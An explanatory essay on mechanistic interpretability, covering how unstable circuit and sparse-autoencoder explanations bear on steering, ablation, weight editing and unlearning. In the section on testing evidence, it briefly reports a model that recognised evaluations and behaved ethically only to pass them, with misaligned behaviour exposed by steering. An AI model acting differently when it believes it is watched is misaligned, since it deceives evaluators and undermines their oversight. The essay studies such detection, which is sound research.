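# When an unstable explanation can justify intervening on an AI model

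## Interventions on a model and the explanations behind them

Large language models are neural networks that produce text. Developers choose how a model learns, but training determines what it computes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out those computations after training. They produce mechanistic explanations, which describe which internal parts of a model produce a behaviour, and how. Researchers also use these explanations to deliberately change a model's internals, and such a change is called an intervention. Many of the explanations are unstable, meaning that they vary with things that should not matter, such as the sample of prompts, the random seed or the choice between defensible methods.

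Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta released in 2024, tends to answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) found that this error depends on the layout of the prompt. The model got the comparison wrong every time in a question-and-answer layout and right every time in a plainer one. Sandoval found that the two runs diverge at layer 25 of the model's 32 layers, but copying the whole internal state of the correct run into the incorrect run around that layer produced gibberish. Copying only the output of the attention heads, one kind of component, at layer 10 corrected the answer in all 1,000 trials. Sandoval concluded that the even-numbered heads in layer 10 carry out the comparison and that the question-and-answer layout drowns out their output.

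*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the same fault to the way the model's input software splits numbers. The software turns 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9", and the model then compares 11 with 9. On this explanation, the fault starts before the first layer. The two explanations may be compatible, since a bad split at the input could cause the error through layer 10. They still suggest quite different repairs, and the layer-10 repair works on the question Sandoval tried it on.

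A team that has such a repair, but also a second analysis that supports a different explanation, has some reasons for caution in this case. Sandoval ran the model at temperature 0, where a model gives practically the same output to the same prompt every time, so a thousand successes on one question are little more evidence than one. Of the five pairs of numbers Sandoval tried, only two showed the fault, and the repair fixed 9.8 and 9.11 but never 10.9 and 10.11. These concerns are about how widely the repair works, and they would apply even if the team were certain that the explanation was correct.

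### What is inside the model

Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed list of whole words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks. The cuts depend on how often characters occur together in the training text, not on arithmetic. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, thousands of them in a real model) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. After the final layer, it converts the last vector into a score for every token that could come next.

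Each layer has two parts. The attention heads move information between positions in the text, so that the vector at the end of a question can take in something about "9.8". The MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on:

new vector = old vector + attention update + MLP update

This running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, describe it as the channel through which all the components exchange information. Because it is a sum, researchers can ask what any single component contributed to it. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, as surveys usually do.)

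Suppose the vectors had only three entries, and the residual stream at some position was (2, −1, 0). The attention heads add (0, 1, 1), which makes (2, 0, 1). The MLP takes that as its input and adds (−1, 0, 2), which makes (1, 0, 3). All of these numbers are activations, which the model computes afresh for every prompt. The weights are the numbers in the matrices that produced the two updates. Training sets them, and they stay the same across prompts until somebody changes them.

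### Steering, ablation, editing and unlearning

Steering means adding a chosen vector v, the steering vector, to the activation h while the model runs. The later layers then work from h + αv, where the number α sets the strength. A common way to get v is to average the activations over examples of the wanted behaviour and subtract the average over examples of the unwanted one. If polite answers average (1, 2, 3) and rude ones (1, 0, 4), then v is (0, 2, −1). With α at 0.5, steering turns the (1, 0, 3) above into (1, 1, 2.5).

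Ablation means removing or replacing one part's contribution. If the attention update in the example is set to zero, the MLP receives (2, −1, 0) instead of (2, 0, 1), so its own update may change too. Researchers often use the part's average output instead of zeros. They can also use its output from a different prompt, which they call patching, as in Sandoval's repair. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers may ablate a component either to learn whether it matters or because its effect is unwelcome.

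Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about a particular fact, such as who runs a company. The editor picks a small set of weights, often in the MLPs of a few layers, and searches for a change that produces the new answer while preserving the model's behaviour on a separate set of prompts. Zhang and colleagues write this as minimising L(target) + λ·L(preservation), where the first term measures failure to produce the new answer, the second measures failure to preserve behaviour, and λ sets how much the second matters. ROME, a well-known method, edits single facts, and its successor MEMIT edits many together.

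Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has some knowledge or ability, without retraining it from scratch. The usual reasons are a person's request for deletion, a copyright claim, or knowledge that could help someone do serious harm. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) distinguishes unlearning, which removes knowledge or abilities, from editing, which corrects or inserts them. Removal is harder to check than editing because an edited model's new answer can be observed directly, whereas behavioural tests, as Barez and colleagues note, can confirm that an ability is present but not that it is absent.

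Steering and ablation change activations at run time and leave the weights as they were, so an operator can switch them off between prompts. Editing and unlearning normally change the weights, so their effects persist for every prompt and every user until the operator restores a saved copy of the old weights. The division is not strict, since someone can make an ablation permanent by zeroing the relevant weights, but it affects how easily a team can undo a mistake. A team can withdraw a bad steering vector in minutes, but it cannot remove a bad edit from copies of the model that other people have already downloaded.

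### The explanations that guide them

All of these methods need a target. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) describes the field's working assumption as a two-step programme of finding where the network determines a behaviour and then intervening there. The results of the first step vary a good deal.

The simplest result is a direction, a single line through the space of activations that is claimed to correspond to some property, such as the tendency to refuse a request. Moving along the line should give more refusal or less. Researchers find a direction by subtracting averages, as in the steering example, or by training a probe, a small classifier that tells two groups of activations apart, and using its weights. To measure how much of the property an activation has, they multiply each of its entries by the matching entry of the direction and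 add the products. With the direction (0, 2, −1), the activation (1, 0, 3) scores −3, and its steered version (1, 1, 2.5) scores −0.5. Because the same method produces both the explanation and the tool for intervening, it is easy to mistake an intervention that works for a discovery about the model.

To look for a direction in this way, a researcher must already have a concept in mind. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) try to find directions without one. A network's single units, its neurons, are poor candidates for explanation because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers instead record a model's activations and train a small second network to rewrite each one as a much longer list of numbers, then rebuild the original from the list. Zhang and colleagues put the usual length at 16 to 128 times that of the activation. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt version and the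 total size of the entries, which pushes most entries to zero on any given input. Each entry has its own direction, called a feature. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a label for it. Sandoval's features at layer 10, for example, include a "decimal handler" and a "magnitude comparator". The labels are guesses about what the texts have in common, and the training objective does not reward features for being meaningful to people.

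A localisation identifies a place in the model, such as a layer, a head or a group of neurons. The easiest ways to find one only observe the model. The logit lens, which led Sandoval to layer 25, converts the residual stream at a middle layer into next-token scores as though the model ended there. But a fault may become visible somewhere other than where it arises, so stronger methods intervene. Causal tracing, the standard example for facts, takes three runs. In the first, the researcher gives the model a sentence about the location of the Space Needle and records all the activations. In the second, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the model loses the answer "Seattle". In the third, the researcher keeps the same noise but restores the recorded activation at one layer and one position. If "Seattle" comes back, that activation carried information needed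 for the answer. Repeating the third run for every layer and position gives a map of where the model carries this information.

A circuit is a more ambitious explanation because it describes how the parts work together. Barez and colleagues define it as part of the model's computational graph, with components or features as the nodes and the flow of information between them as the edges. The textbook example involves two attention heads and the sequence A B C A B, which a model should continue with C. The head in the earlier layer adds information to each position about the token just before it. The later head, called the induction head, uses this information to find the position that followed the first B and copies the C there. To find a circuit, researchers take a prompt that produces the behaviour and a nearly identical one that does not. They replace the signal along one connection at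 a time with its value from the second prompt, and keep the connections whose replacement disrupts the behaviour. A large model has far too many connections to test each one this way, so faster methods estimate the effects from gradients and test only the promising candidates.

In *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits and intervening on them, a user can pass the scores from a discovered circuit straight to a steering routine, which computes a steering vector at each high-scoring node. The toolkit's editing methods change only MLP layers in the circuit. If another seed would have produced a different circuit, the intervention would have been different too.

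### True, stable, or merely useful

People who work with these methods often fail to distinguish whether an explanation is true, whether it is stable, and whether acting on it works. The layer-10 repair worked, but that doesn't prove that the explanation behind it is right. The repair may still be sound even though another analysis conflicts with that explanation.

An explanation is true if it describes what the model actually does, which can be hard to determine. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model translates "the doctor" into Spanish as *el doctor*, and a researcher finds a neuron that causes the masculine *el*. In the toy data behind the example, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. The neuron could stand for "doctor", in which case the model infers a person's sex from their profession, a bias someone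 might want to remove, or it could stand for "male", in which case the model simply registers that the person is a man. The data fit both interpretations equally well, so the explanation is non-identifiable, meaning that the available evidence does not determine which one is correct.

That explanation could still be stable. Barez and colleagues use "stability" to mean robustness to things that shouldn't matter, such as random seeds, small changes of settings and paraphrases of the prompts. A researcher who drew fresh samples from the same toy data could find the same neuron and wrongly call it the "doctor" neuron every time.

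An unstable explanation can also be correct. Sandoval reports that any eight of the sixteen even-numbered heads are enough for the repair. If that holds, two careful searches could return sets of eight with no head in common, and either set would be enough. The next section covers the empirical question of how often explanations change in practice, and for which of these reasons.

Whether an intervention works is a separate question from whether the explanation behind it is correct. Barez and colleagues treat successful steering as evidence that a representation influences behaviour, but warn against treating it as an account of how the behaviour comes about. The added vector may shift several features at once, or affect the output through a pathway that has little to do with the mechanism the researcher had in mind. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish localisation from steerability because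 a researcher may correctly identify where a model determines something and still be unable to change it there.

The rival account based on tokens gives the team with the layer-10 repair a reason to doubt the explanation, but does not diminish the repair's success on 9.8 and 9.11. The doubt matters when the team relies on the explanation to predict cases it has not tested. If the even-numbered heads really are the model's machinery for comparing numbers, the repair might be expected to carry over to 10.9 and 10.11. It did not, although the plain layout gave no clear answer on that pair either, so there may have been nothing sound to copy. Sandoval suggests that the tokeniser treats those numbers differently, which is close to the rival account. Before using the repair on decimals in general, a team would have to test it on a broad range of them. What else the team would have to show depends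 on the standard for justifying an intervention.

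## What makes an explanation unstable

An explanation of a model can change for four main reasons. The first is sampling noise, because a researcher who draws a different hundred prompts for the same behaviour gets somewhat different measurements. The second is the random seed, which sets the starting weights of a tool such as a sparse autoencoder, so two training runs on the same data can give different results. The third is the choice of method, since more than one is often defensible. Fourth, an explanation may be non-identifiable, as with the neuron in the previous section that could stand for either "doctor" or "male".

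The remedy depends on the source of the instability. More prompts reduce sampling noise. Agreement on a standard method stops analysts from contradicting each other, although they may then all make the same mistake. More data of the same kind does not fix non-identifiability. Another million sentences from the same toy data would leave that neuron exactly as ambiguous, but a few sentences about female doctors could resolve the ambiguity.

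### How much two circuits overlap

Researchers usually compare circuits with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges that two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two circuits have ten edges each and share eight, they have twelve distinct edges in total, and J is 8/12, or 0.67. If they share five, J is 5/15, or 0.33. The index also drops when the circuits differ in size. A ten-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a hundred-edge circuit scores only 0.1, even though the two are consistent.

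### Drawing the prompts again

A circuit is an estimate from a sample of prompts, much as a poll is an estimate from a sample of voters. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much that estimate varies. They used three small models (GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version) and three standard tasks. In indirect object identification, the model must finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the other two tasks, it must produce a verb that agrees with its noun or a year later than the one in the prompt. For each task, they made 100 new datasets by bootstrap resampling, drawing prompts at random from the original set and putting each one back before the next draw. A resampled set of the original size repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of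 them. They reran the full discovery procedure on each set.

Circuits found from bootstrap resamples of the prompts had a mean Jaccard index of 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges. Entirely new datasets from the same generator gave 0.790, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.799. Oddly, dropping some prompts and repeating others changed the circuits more than replacing all of them did. Méloux and colleagues compare the bootstrap to working with a smaller sample.

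They also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model. It averaged 0.440 under the bootstrap, 0.300 on new datasets and 0.150 on paraphrases. The paraphrase average leaves out verb agreement, on which circuits from one of the Llama models had errors of about 0.75, so the three figures are not strictly comparable. A circuit that disagrees with the model on 44% of prompts is a poor explanation even if it is stable, and this poor fit may cause some of the instability.

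The procedure scores every edge on every prompt, averages the scores and keeps the edges with the highest averages, so small fluctuations can change which edges it keeps. In GPT-2 small, an edge's score had a standard deviation of about half its mean even when the researchers computed each effect exactly. With the usual fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. For example, two edges might have true averages of 1.00 and 1.05 and a standard deviation of 1.2. With 100 prompts, each measured average is uncertain by about 0.12, so the measured order is not much more reliable than chance. If the cut-off falls between the two edges, an edge will enter or leave the circuit from one sample to the next. With 10,000 prompts, the uncertainty falls to 0.012 and the order is mostly stable.

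Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean index under the bootstrap is at least 0.8, and their own average is well below that.

### A guarantee against changes to the dataset

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) tries to replace such measurements with a guarantee. The method deletes each example from the dataset with probability p, runs any discovery algorithm on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. It certifies a component as in the circuit if the component appears in a large enough share of the runs, and as out if it is absent from a large enough share. Otherwise the method abstains, and the component is left out of the final circuit.

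The theorem says that, with 99.9% confidence, a certified decision about a component would stay the same after any r insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

and τ is the required share of the votes. The brackets mean rounding down. For image models, Anani and colleagues normally set p to 0.6 and τ to 0.95. The formula then gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single change to the dataset. Covering five changes at the same τ requires deleting about 90% of the examples in each run, which only works if the dataset is large enough for a tenth of it to produce a sensible circuit. They report guarantees of up to 59 changes on larger datasets.

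Leaving out the undecided components seems to do little harm. On three language tasks in GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched the ordinary ones at 100% accuracy with 38% to 75% fewer edges. On ImageNet photographs, certified circuits reached 95% accuracy, compared with 83% for ordinary ones. This is apparently because the unstable components often responded to things that merely accompany the object, such as the wrist under a digital watch.

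The guarantee covers only one of the four sources of instability. It holds the discovery algorithm fixed, so it does not cover differences that arise when an analyst chooses another algorithm. It also does not make the explanation true, since the method can certify that a neuron belongs in the circuit without anyone knowing what the neuron represents.

### Analysts who make different choices

Méloux and colleagues also varied the method while keeping the data fixed. On the year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one setting of a popular circuit discovery method gave a circuit of 28 edges with an error of 0.19. Changing how the method averaged scores and replaced activations gave a circuit of 10 edges with an error of 0.20. The two circuits shared only three edges, a Jaccard index of 0.086, and their errors were so close that accuracy gives little reason to prefer either one.

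In *Explanation Multiplicity*, the largest study of this kind, Mahale (2026) tested whether two competent analysts with the same model and the same tool would file compatible technical documentation under the EU AI Act. The study used GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. Mahale varied seven things: the discovery objective, the ablation method, the altered prompts used for comparison, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts, and the seed that selects them. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before running the main experiment. One of the seven discovery objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations, or specifications. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a claim about where in the model the behaviour mainly sits (early,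 middle or late layers) and how widely it spreads.

Pairs of specifications gave different claims 73.2% of the time. With nine different claims, the maximum possible rate was 88.9%. The most common claim (41.1%) was that the behaviour was distributed and in the early layers, and the next (28.5%) was that it was sparse and in the late layers. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%. The choice of evaluation metric mattered most, but 59.4% of pairs still disagreed when Mahale fixed it, so no single choice was responsible for the disagreement.

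Differences in circuit size inflate these figures. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a pair at those extremes cannot overlap by more than 0.1%, even if the large circuit contains the small one. Such pairs make up 18% of the total. The early-layer claims came mostly from large circuits and the late-layer claims mostly from small ones, so some of the contradiction could come from analysts keeping different numbers of edges from similar rankings. The mix of specifications is also uneven, because the threshold rule rejected 78% of the circuits under one metric and almost none under another.

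Mahale's own control for size gives a more useful number. Among circuits of the same size, and with size left out of the claim, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. That average covers some very different cases. At 5,000 edges or more, every specification gave the same claim, whereas 45% of pairs of ten-edge circuits differed. Random circuits of matching sizes disagreed more often, in 38.2% of pairs, so the discovery methods do pick up something real about the model. (For circuits above a few hundred edges the comparison means little, since a random draw that large touches nearly every component and almost always yields the same claim.)

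The 73% comes from one task in one small model from 2019, and Mahale had planned but not yet run a replication on a second model, so it is not a reliable estimate of how often explanations fail in general. Still, the result makes it hard to treat a single circuit, found with a single set of defaults, as an established fact about where in a model a behaviour is located.

Changing the seed that selects the prompts made almost no difference to Mahale's claims. This doesn't necessarily contradict the bootstrap results, because the two studies measure different things. Different prompts may replace many individual edges without moving most of the circuit from the early layers to the late ones.

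### Different circuits that do the same work

Low overlap does not prove that two circuits describe different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task that involves copying a word from earlier in a sequence. They kept the method fixed and varied only how common the words in the prompts were. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, and the mean overlap between circuits for different word frequencies ranged from 0.76 in the smallest model to 0.37 in the largest. At first sight, the larger models seem to use separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

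The researchers tested this by taking the edges common to all the conditions and adding the edges that only one condition had produced. The average gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on the condition the added edges came from, whereas machinery for rare words should help mainly with rare words. A core of edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in all but the smallest model. Repeated runs on words of the same frequency also differed almost as much as runs on words of different frequencies. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the discovery algorithm picks from a family of interchangeable circuits. As a check, they trained small models to use two separate rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

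The circuits are not perfect substitutes for each other. In the largest model, circuits found on common words got 72% of rare-word prompts right, while circuits found on rare words got 92% of common-word prompts right. The researchers attribute the difference to the rare-word circuits being bigger.

Mahale argues that this cannot explain the disagreements in GPT-2, because interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for complete agreement, was only 0.015. But many of Mahale's circuits barely do the task. The smallest were right about 51% of the time, roughly the same as guessing between the two names, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. The largest were right about 95% of the time and agreed with each other on 92% of prompts, but their kappa was still below 0.05. In the copying study, by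 contrast, every circuit from the four larger models kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. The two findings are compatible because accurate circuits from one method can be interchangeable even if circuits of mixed quality from many methods are not.

### When every explanation fits

In a small enough network, researchers can list every candidate explanation and count how many pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that had learned the XOR function. XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and combine the results.

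A search of this network found 85 different circuits that gave the right answer on every test input. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates. A second search worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like the steps of each. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

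XOR has only four possible inputs, so a researcher cannot choose among the competing explanations by testing more inputs. Choosing would require a different kind of evidence or a stricter standard for what counts as an explanation. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of valid circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

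These are toy networks, and language models may be less ambiguous because they have to learn many more things. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic functions at once, the number of valid explanations fell, at least up to four functions. Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model to check whether the same happens there. In their later work on resampling, they note that non-identifiability would produce unstable circuits, but that unstable circuits don't prove non-identifiability, since noise can produce them too.

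### Features that depend on the seed

In a sparse autoencoder, the random seed can change the explanation even when the data and the method stay the same. In symbols, with h for the activation, z for the list of feature strengths and ĥ for the rebuilt activation, an SAE computes:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ keeps the strengths from going negative and sets most of them to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training sets the matrices W and the constants b to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + α·R(z), the reconstruction error plus the penalty on active features. (A common variant, TopK, keeps only the k largest strengths.) Two sets of features that rebuild the activations equally well, with equally few features active, get the same score.

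Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each feature with a partner in the other SAE and counted it as shared if the two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 46 degrees or less). On the small model Pythia-160M, 42% of features were shared. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Some features without a good partner were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest match in the other SAE responded to stray characters inside longer words.

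If a feature appears in one SAE but not in a second, the comparison cannot show whether SAEs rarely learn that feature or the second one happened to miss it. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. About 52% of the features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in 5% of them or fewer. The recurring features tended to stand for phrases and concepts, such as "no longer", while the unstable ones more often stood for spelling patterns, such as words that begin with "Div".

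The researchers then switched features off to see how much each group mattered. They switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones because unstable features are active less often. Removing the unstable features still barely affected the reconstruction and only modestly affected the model's next-token predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. The comparison averages over many features and ordinary text, so a particular unstable feature could still matter a good deal for a particular prompt.

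The unstable features differed from run to run but occupied much the same region of activation space. Different sets of directions can describe the same region. In a plane, for example, one SAE might use the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another might use the same pair turned by 45 degrees, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The activation (3, 1) is 3 times the first SAE's first direction plus 1 times its second, and also 2.83 times (0.71, 0.71) plus 1.41 times (0.71, −0.71). Both descriptions are exact, and each uses two features. If the activations cluster along certain lines, the pressure to use few features favours directions that follow those lines. If they spread evenly around the plane, neither pair has an advantage, and the starting weights determine which directions the SAE learns.

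In this example, the old and new directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71, which would barely count as a match. The similarity can be lower with more dimensions. In four dimensions, a set of perpendicular directions that includes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) can describe everything the four axes can, but that direction has a similarity of only 0.5 to each axis.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which they knew the true features. SAEs almost perfectly recovered the features that each had their own direction, but not the 20 that shared a single plane. The researchers do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. The unstable features in GPT-2 also span a large region, about 60% of the available dimensions by the researchers' measure, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Two regions of that size will overlap to some extent whatever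 they contain.

More training reduces instability up to a point. In the same GPT-2 setting, the unstable share fell as training went from 10 million tokens towards 10 billion, then levelled off at about 8%. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens from Google's Gemma-2-2B. The share of closely matching features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. They also proved that SAEs trained on part of the data and on all of it converge to the same features under certain conditions. One is that every optimal solution contains the same features, and adding data can't make that true.

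Changing the training objective can also help. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights to SAEs for a very small model, Pythia-70M. Among the features that survived, the share common to different seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But most features did not survive; in the SAE used for steering, 1,699 of 16,384 remained. Steering with a feature succeeded in 13.0% of trials, up from 6.3%, but this excludes 115 of the 300 sampled features because they had no usable label. If none of those could steer the model, the rate over the whole sample would be 8.0%, so the gain in steering looks less secure than the gain in stability.

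### Instability that matters for an intervention

Suppose a team is ablating part of the activation (3, 1) in the plane from the example above. If it removes everything in the plane, the result is (0, 0), whichever pair of directions its SAE found. If it removes a single feature, the result depends on the seed. Removing (1, 0) leaves (0, 1), while removing (0.71, 0.71) leaves (1, −1). The two SAEs disagree by the same amount in both cases, but the disagreement changes the result only when the team removes a single feature.

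An explanation can be unstable in details that are irrelevant to the intervention, or in its account of what the intervention will do. Which kind of instability a circuit has can depend on what a team wants to do with it. In the copying task, a team that wants to disable copying altogether could target the shared core and ignore the edges that appear only sometimes. A team that wants to disable copying only for rare words would be relying on a separate mechanism that probably does not exist. Mahale's split between early and late layers doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know that the model can pick out the right name, but a team about to edit one of those layers has to know which claim is right.

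Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest that the lack of a unique explanation for their XOR network may not matter to someone who needs only prediction and control. This holds only if the surviving explanations agree about the effect of the planned intervention. Features from different seeds may agree about the effect of an ablation, and different steering vectors may produce the same output, but a team has to check its particular case. The overlap score is not a substitute for this check, because two circuits with an overlap of 0.9 may still disagree about the one edge that the team plans to cut.

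## What it takes to justify an intervention

Whether success on every tested prompt is enough to justify a planned ablation or edit depends on six standards, four of which concern the intervention itself. Efficacy is how far the intervention produces the intended change. Specificity is how far it leaves everything else unchanged, and failures of specificity are side effects. Generality is how far the effect holds on inputs unlike those tested. Persistence is how far the effect survives later changes to the model, such as further training.

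An intervention can do well on one of these and badly on another. The layer-10 repair had perfect efficacy on 9.8 and 9.11 but poor generality, since it never fixed 10.9 and 10.11. A steering vector strong enough to make a model refuse every dangerous request may also make it refuse requests for recipes, which is a failure of specificity. Specificity usually takes much more testing than efficacy because side effects could turn up anywhere.

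The other two standards, reversibility and stakes, depend on how the team uses the intervention. Reversibility is how quickly and completely someone can undo the intervention and its consequences. Stakes are how much harm a failure would do and how many people it would affect. Both standards matter because the evidence a claim needs depends on how harmful it would be to get the claim wrong. Philosophers of science call this inductive risk. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, explains that anyone deciding whether to accept a hypothesis has to weigh the harm of accepting a false one against the harm of rejecting a true one.

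### The same evidence in two settings

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the company's existing tests found misaligned behaviour 0% of the time. According to Nanda and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become better at detecting that it was being tested, and it chose the most ethical action to pass. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%.

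One hypothetical team wants to run a vector like this for an hour in a closed test, while another wants to ship a weight edit to millions of people. The guidelines for a drug have changed, and the edit makes a medical assistant state the new maximum dose. Each team has tried its intervention on 300 prompts drawn at random from the kind it expects and has seen no failures.

If the true failure rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of a clean run is

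(1 − p)^300

At p = 1%, this comes to 0.049. A failure rate of 1% or more would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time, so each team can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n clean tests is 3/n.

A 1% limit on the failure rate is probably enough for the team with the steering vector. If the hour produces 2,000 responses, a 1% failure rate spoils about 20. Researchers can read the odd ones, and they remove the vector when the hour ends. If people ask the edited assistant a million questions about the drug each month, the same rate means 10,000 wrong answers a month, some of them dangerous. The company can restore the old weights on its own servers, but that won't help someone who has already taken an overdose because of a wrong answer. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million clean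 tests.

A short test can still have high stakes if a big decision depends on it. When steering raises the measured rate from 0% to 8%, a faulty vector leads the company to investigate unnecessarily. If the rate had stayed at 0% and the company had released the model because of that result, a faulty vector could have hidden a problem from everyone who later used the model.

The 1% limit also depends on conditions that are easy to violate. The prompts must be independent draws. Sandoval's 1,000 successes on a single question count as roughly one draw, and one success shows only that the failure rate is below 95%. The team must also choose the intervention before testing it. If it tries 20 vectors that each fail 1% of the time, and their failures are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one vector passes all 300 prompts. The team would have to retest that vector on new prompts.

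Most importantly, the 1% limit on the failure rate applies only to the kinds of input the team tested. Suppose the 300 prompts represent 98% of real questions about the drug, and the other 2% are in a language the team did not test. The edit might fail on all of those, so the overall limit is about 3% (0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 100%). Another 3,000 tests without a failure in the original language would lower it only to about 2.1%, whereas 300 in the missing language would lower it to about 1%.

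### The argument from understanding

Someone might say that no amount of testing makes up for not knowing how an intervention works. Spelled out, the argument is:

- To use an intervention safely, a team must be able to predict what it will do in cases nobody has tested.
- Only a correct explanation of the model supports such predictions.
- Nobody knows whether an unstable explanation is correct.
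- So a team with only an unstable explanation cannot use the intervention safely.

The dose edit requires predicting untested cases, because users can type anything. The need is less clear for narrower uses. An auditor with a fixed list of 2,000 prompts can run every one with and without the vector. But the auditor still seems to need predictions if the goal is to learn how the model will behave after release, since those cases are untested. The auditor is then assuming that the steered model behaves as the ordinary model would if it did not suspect a test, and whether that holds depends on what the vector does. If the auditor only wants to find bad behaviour worth investigating, a rough account of what the vector does is enough.

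It is sometimes possible to predict untested cases without a correct explanation. The 300 clean tests support a prediction about the next prompt of the same kind with no explanation at all. An incorrect explanation can also predict well. In the toy data where every doctor is male, a researcher who wrongly labels the "male" neuron "doctor" will predict its effects perfectly. The label would give wrong predictions once the data included a female doctor, and a correct explanation is valuable because it covers such cases. The need for a correct explanation therefore grows as the use moves away from the tests, but the explanation has to be correct only about whatever determines the intervention's effect.

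Even when explanations are unstable, the team doesn't need to know which one is correct if they differ only in details that don't affect the intervention. (The next section gives the exact condition.) One objection is that the team has compared only the explanations it found, and there can be many others, as the XOR network showed. Testing on new kinds of input reduces this worry but can't remove it.

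### The argument from results

A more practical team might answer that the intervention works and that this is what matters. Its argument is:

- Intervening is itself an experiment, so it can show what the intervention causes without a theory of how.
- The intervention worked in tests with proper controls.
- Deployment resembles the tests.
- So the intervention will work in deployment.

An experiment of this kind shows the effect of a whole procedure, including the layer, the strength and the prompts that supplied the vector. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, that the effect may come from how the researcher intervened rather than from the intended variable. A team whose "honesty vector" makes answers more accurate has therefore not shown that the vector represents honesty. The team can fairly reply that it only wanted more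 accurate answers, as long as the procedure stays fixed. A new layer, strength or model version needs new tests.

Proper controls would include the same prompts without the intervention and, for steering, a random vector of the same length. These controls only help establish whether the intervention caused the measured result, which may be a poor substitute for the result the team cares about. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss real strategic deception. The team can address this problem by measuring the outcome that matters, along with a wide range of possible side effects, but it may have to rely on a substitute for harms that are rare or slow to appear.

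The assumption that deployment resembles the tests is the hardest to defend. Any two sets of prompts differ in some ways, and deciding which differences matter requires some idea of how the intervention works. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013) make this point about applying drug trial results to new patients in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*. Even someone who simply expects the same result again needs some basis for judging that the new patients are relevantly similar.

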